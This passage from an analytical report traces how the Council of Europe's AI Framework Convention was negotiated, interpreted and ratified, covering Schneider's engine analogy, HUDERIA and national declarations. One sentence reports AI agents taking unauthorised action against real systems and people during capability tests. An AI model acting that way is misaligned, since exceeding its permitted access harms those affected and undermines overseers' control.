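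In May 2022 the bureau still expected HUDERIA to become an appendix to the treaty, according to the Council of Europe. In January 2023 Schneider proposed separating the two, arguing that both were too complex and important to negotiate together. The treaty would contain a general duty to assess risks, HUDERIA would give non-binding guidance, and a practical model would help states to apply it. The committee agreed to make HUDERIA a separate, non-binding document. This is one of the clearest cases of Schneider shaping the outcome, because the official report identifies the proposal as his.

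HUDERIA has five steps. Users examine the context in which a system will operate, involve the people it may affect, assess its impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, plan how to reduce the harm, and repeat the process as the system or its use changes. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, and the secretariat presented the draft together. The CAI published the methodology in November 2024.

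The separation allowed governments to accept the treaty without accepting a detailed method, but the treaty's article on risk also became weaker. The zero draft defined practices that states might prohibit, including some forms of emotion recognition and social scoring. The July draft named none, but it required states to set up mechanisms for bans or moratoriums. The adopted text requires states only to assess whether such measures are needed. Hoxtell credits civil society with securing the duty to assess impacts. The zero draft already contained a version of that duty, so civil society groups may have helped keep it but did not introduce it.

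### What delegates said about Schneider

At EuroDIG, Hernández Ramos told Schneider that he had done "a very terrific job" and admitted that he had not expected the committee to finish in time. He also said that Schneider had believed "from the very beginning" that European countries could not set general standards alone. Fairchild also thanked Schneider. Wolfgang Benedek of the University of Graz asked what a binding treaty added if states could rely on companies to regulate themselves, and Fairchild defended the compromise by saying that "a half loaf is better than no loaf".

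This praise is weak evidence of how well Schneider chaired. He was moderating the panel, Hernández Ramos had served on his bureau, and both delegates had a stake in the treaty's success. Their admissions about what they gave up are more useful, because they had less reason to make them in front of him.

The official reports support the claim about Schneider's global outlook. In late 2022, before the negotiations began, he and the secretariat promoted the CAI's work at meetings in Addis Ababa and Gran Canaria, where they spoke with delegates from South America, Africa and Asia. Fairchild recalled that several South American countries later joined the talks.

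## What both men have said since, and how the treaty has fared, 2024 to 2026

Schneider spent much of 2024 explaining how a treaty with such general duties could be useful. He argued that the negotiators had never expected it to work alone, and that governments, courts and standards bodies would add the detail over time, as they had for an earlier technology.

### Schneider's engine comparison

In June 2024 Schneider published an essay with Chatham House, a London think tank, that compared AI systems to engines. Engines took over repetitive physical labour, and AI is now taking over repetitive mental work, including skilled work such as translation. Countries gradually made separate rules for the machines that engines power, the people who operate them, the fuel and the infrastructure, rather than a single "engine law". In slides from that November, Schneider put the number of such norms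 in the thousands. Air traffic rules vary much less between countries than road traffic rules do. He expected AI to need at least as varied a mix of laws, technical standards and customs.

On this view, regulators should look mainly at how people use AI. *AI Governance Day*, a report by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, quotes Schneider as saying that what counts is "the function of the engine, the effect of the tool". A chatbot that recommends films and one that advises a judge would face different rules, even if both ran on the same model.

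Schneider admitted that the analogy was "far from perfect", because people can copy software at will and send it across borders instantly, AI systems can change as they learn, and sometimes even their creators do not understand them. He concluded that lawmakers should work in smaller and faster steps, issuing regulatory "updates" or "releases" as software companies do, and might even need AI to help develop the rules. His own committee took two years from its first meeting to the treaty's adoption, and he did not explain how parliaments could keep up the faster pace and still debate what they were passing.

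He also noted that the same AI system can serve very different purposes, which is a bigger problem for the analogy than he acknowledged. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, point out that a model acquires its capabilities in training and every product built on it inherits them. These may include the ability to help make a chemical weapon or attack a computer network. A regulator who examines one product at a time may miss these shared capabilities. The EU AI Act therefore places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models.

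The Convention has no such tier. Its drafters chose to address the effects of AI rather than "a particular technology, such as generative AI services", as the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin puts it (GPPi, 2026). The institute thinks this should help the treaty last.

Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions that host no developer of the most capable models. Prohibitions there concern what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law, and outside the EU no jurisdiction legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Schneider therefore described quite accurately how most governments approach AI. Schwab and colleagues say the drawback of this approach is that enforcement has to wait until harm occurs.

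A model can also cause harm before it is put to any use that could be regulated. Schwab and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which in July 2026 reported nineteen cases of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during capability tests. According to the Council of Europe's overview of the treaty, the Convention exempts research and development unless testing may interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It might therefore cover only some of these cases.

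A practical argument supports Schneider's position. Schwab and colleagues report the analyst Anton Leicht's view that countries without leading developers have little influence over how companies build models and should focus on how people deploy them. Most of the Convention's signatories have no leading developers, though the United States does.

### Clear duties, open methods

At EuroDIG in June 2024, Schneider said of the Convention that "the what is clear" while states had options in the "how", according to Digital Watch's transcript. For example, a party must let people complain to an authority about an AI system that has violated their rights, but can choose which authority. He expected putting the treaty into practice to be at least as complex as writing it.

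Schneider relied on HUDERIA for much of the detail missing from the treaty. At the UN's Internet Governance Forum in December 2024, he said that a treaty meant to last ten or "hopefully 20" years had to be very general. He said the CAI had just adopted about 20 pages of guidance on HUDERIA and would follow it with a much more detailed document that included questionnaires. The committee was also working with international standards bodies, he said, because programmers are more familiar with standards than with treaties. These remarks come from Digital Watch's *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights* (2024), a machine-generated transcript that confuses some of the speakers, but the passage fits Schneider's role and what he said elsewhere.

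Hoxtell reports that the Council of Europe trained about 100 people from 30 countries to use HUDERIA in June 2025. Canada had already contributed a case study on its immigration department's AI systems, its delegate David Fairchild told the EuroDIG panel. But no state has to use the method, and Hoxtell warns that its flexibility could lead countries to apply the treaty inconsistently. He also found it unclear whether funding for the training would continue.

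Schneider prefers flexible rules, but he was sceptical about companies. When Mario Hernández Ramos of Spain told the same panel that the conflict between innovation and human rights was a false one, Schneider disagreed, speaking "as an economist". He said that in a capitalist society the faster company gets rich and the slower one disappears, so companies have an incentive to go right up to the limits of what human rights allow. This seems right, but it is a better argument for firm rules than for flexible ones. If companies will go as far as the law lets them, the law's limits matter a great deal, and the Convention lets each state decide much of what those limits are for private companies.

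Schneider added in his slides that the winners from AI would have to share their gains with the losers for everyone to accept the technology. He did not say how, and the Convention has no provision for such sharing.

Schneider claimed less for the treaty on democracy, acknowledging that it was much more specific on human rights. The EuroDIG audience had ranked disinformation as its greatest concern in a poll, but he had doubts about defining it by law, offered no solution and said the problem remained unsolved. Hernández Ramos replied that a judge can identify a particular deepfake more easily than a legislator can define disinformation in advance. Leaving the decision to judges would avoid a sweeping law on truth, but part of the state would still decide what was false.

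### Strojin's account of the two laws

By 2024 Strojin was working in the private sector. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Sancin, Kovič Dine and colleagues, 2024), the proceedings of a conference in Ljubljana that June, lists him as a partner at Deloitte Legal in Slovenia and head of its Central European centre for AI regulation, where he worked mainly on AI compliance and governance. It also lists him as vice-chair of the CAI, so the two roles appear to have overlapped.

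The biography also credits him with work on the 2018 ethical charter on AI in the courts and with involvement in developing the EU AI Act, but it does not specify what he did on either.

Strojin's contribution to the conference compared the Convention with the AI Act. In an abstract written in March 2024, when neither text had final approval, he argued that both had started from the same approach, which was to apply across all sectors, set duties in proportion to risk, and avoid rules tied to particular technologies. He wrote that technology, commercialisation, constitutional and political differences, and "various strategic interests" influenced both texts during the negotiations.

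He did not say whose interests he meant, but Hoxtell's interviews include examples from the treaty talks. The clearest constitutional example is that the Biden administration lacked legal power over private companies. Strategic interests also mattered. The Americans saw the treaty as a possible tool in their rivalry with China, while the European Commission wanted to make sure the treaty did not conflict with the AI Act.

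The evidence on commercial interests is more mixed. According to Hoxtell, companies said little in the negotiations because they saw early on that the treaty would create no new direct obligations for them. But governments raised commercial concerns themselves, and Fairchild recalled that delegations spent a lot of time on how to protect research and development from regulation.

On technology, Strojin's description fits the AI Act better than the Convention. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and the EU's legislators added them as such models spread rapidly. The Convention remained technology-neutral, and its negotiators departed from the original plan mainly by giving states more freedom over private companies and national security.

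Strojin wrote that it was worth examining how these influences would affect the two laws' future effectiveness, but he gave no conclusion in the abstract. One way to judge this is by his 2021 objection to relying on voluntary commitments. The Convention is binding, but it still lets states use voluntary measures to address the risks from private companies.

### Signatures and ratifications

In his slides, Schneider says that 36 countries signed the Convention on 5 September 2024. The Dutch government's treaty register lists ten signatories on that day. Both figures are correct, because the signatories were nine states and the EU, which Schneider counted as its 27 member states. His figure is a reasonable measure of how many countries the treaty might reach, but it exaggerates progress towards entry into force, for which the EU counts only once.

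| Date of signature | Signatories | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU | 10 |
| November 2024 | Montenegro | 11 |
| February to December 2025 | Canada, Japan, Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Ukraine, Uruguay, Bosnia and Herzegovina | 18 |
| January to June 2026 | Armenia, North Macedonia, Albania | 21 |

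By late October 2026 only the EU had ratified the treaty. It did so on 15 May 2026 at a Committee of Ministers meeting in Chișinău, Moldova, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect about three months after the fifth. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the remaining four must come from member states. No EU country has signed separately, and unless one does, the three will have to come from the 15 member states on the list, such as Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Until the treaty takes effect, the Conference of the Parties cannot begin its work, and the treaty's duties do not apply even to the EU.

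An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) stated that the Convention would enter into force on 1 November 2025 after ratifications by the United Kingdom, France and Norway, among others. The register shows no ratification by any of the three, and France is covered only by the EU's signature.

Two years without entry into force is slow but not unusual. The Council of Europe's Cybercrime Convention, which Schneider often cites as a model, also needed five ratifications. It opened for signature in November 2001 and took effect in July 2004. To match that pace, the AI treaty would need its four remaining ratifications by the end of 2026.

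### Support outside Europe

Schneider had defended the treaty's flexibility as necessary for global reach. So far that flexibility has produced signatures but no ratifications. Of the ten countries from outside Europe that joined the negotiations, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru have not. Australia's ambassador for cyber affairs praised the treaty at the December 2024 forum, as did a Turkish official who called a binding instrument "essential", but neither country had signed by October 2026.

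The United States is the most important case because its demands did much to shape the text. With the American government about to change, Allison Peters of the State Department told the same forum that the treaty's priorities had support in both parties. Hoxtell, relying on a government official who took part in the negotiations, considered ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. He wrote in November 2025 that without ratification by major countries outside Europe, the treaty risked becoming a European instrument "with global aspirations but little legitimacy". He thought it would probably coexist with other rules rather than become the dominant global framework. If he is right about the United States, Europe will have accepted a weaker text without binding the country that asked for it.

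The treaty's appeal also varies by region. Schwab and colleagues note that five Latin American countries helped to negotiate it, but no country from Africa or from South or Southeast Asia did. Cameroon and Ghana became observers in the CAI only in 2025, after the text was final.

Schneider continued to promote the Convention in these regions after leaving office. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, he spoke on two panels, one about involving civil society in AI governance and the other about building institutions for AI in the Global South. He also held several bilateral meetings, according to the Council of Europe's *Thomas Schneider, former Vice-Chair of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*. On 2 March he told a panel at the Mobile World Congress, a telecommunications industry meeting in Barcelona, that countries had to cooperate to share the benefits of AI fairly,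 as the Council of Europe's *Ambassador Thomas Schneider speaks on global AI readiness at Mobile World Congress* (2026) reports. Between then and late October, only North Macedonia and Albania signed the Convention. Treaty decisions take years, so this is little evidence of whether his efforts will succeed.

### Three declarations on private companies

Norway, Ukraine and the EU have made the declarations on private companies that Article 3 requires, and the Dutch register reproduces them.

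Norway declared when it signed that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, but it named no law. Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures", without specifying them. It added that the treaty would not apply to its territory under Russian occupation until Ukraine regains control there.

The EU undertook to apply the same principles and obligations as Norway, but "through the implementation of" its AI Act. It noted that other EU laws might also contribute. This is the most informative of the three declarations, because anyone can look up what the AI Act requires. It also shows that the EU expects little to change. Hernández Ramos had predicted at EuroDIG that EU countries would have no problem with the private sector because the AI Act already dealt with it. Schneider replied that governments were finding it "a little bit of a struggle" to carry out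 the EU's many digital laws. Leicht also points to repeated delays in implementing the AI Act.

Hoxtell's main criticism is that exemptions for most private companies and for national security will limit the treaty's effectiveness. Two of the first three declarations, from Norway and the EU, promise to apply the treaty's obligations to companies in full, which is evidence against the first part of his criticism. But Norway and the EU were never the most likely to choose the lighter option. The United States, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and Israel, which all resisted binding rules for companies, have not yet declared their choice. His criticism of the national security exemption still stands, because no declaration can remove that exemption for other states.

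### Switzerland's path to ratification

Switzerland, Schneider's own country, is following something close to his engine model. On 12 February 2025 its government, the Federal Council, decided to ratify the Convention and change Swiss law where necessary. Switzerland signed six weeks later. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Artificial intelligence*, legal changes should be as specific to each sector as possible, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. The implementing bill will cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment.

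The government also plans non-binding measures. In February 2026 an advisory board chaired by the minister Albert Rösti discussed voluntary commitments by industries, codes of ethics and technical standards, according to the Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026). In October the Federal Council confirmed that it was relying on the Convention for its AI policy, according to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026), and planned to review where public authorities use AI and what risks this creates.

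The Swiss government first promised to put the bill out for public consultation by the end of 2026, according to the Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI*, but the Office of Communications now gives the date as spring 2027. Parliament must then debate the bill, so Switzerland is unlikely to ratify the treaty before 2028. Schneider's office is helping the justice ministry draft the bill, but that does not show what he himself has contributed.

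Because of the delay, Switzerland will probably not have ratified the treaty when it hosts the next global AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027. As part of the preparations, the Council of Europe held an anniversary conference at ETH Zurich on 7 September 2026, with Swiss ratification on the agenda. The Council's announcement, *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026), does not mention Schneider. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported that in November the Federal Council rejected a parliamentary motion calling for international rules on severe AI risks, although it shared some of the concerns behind it.
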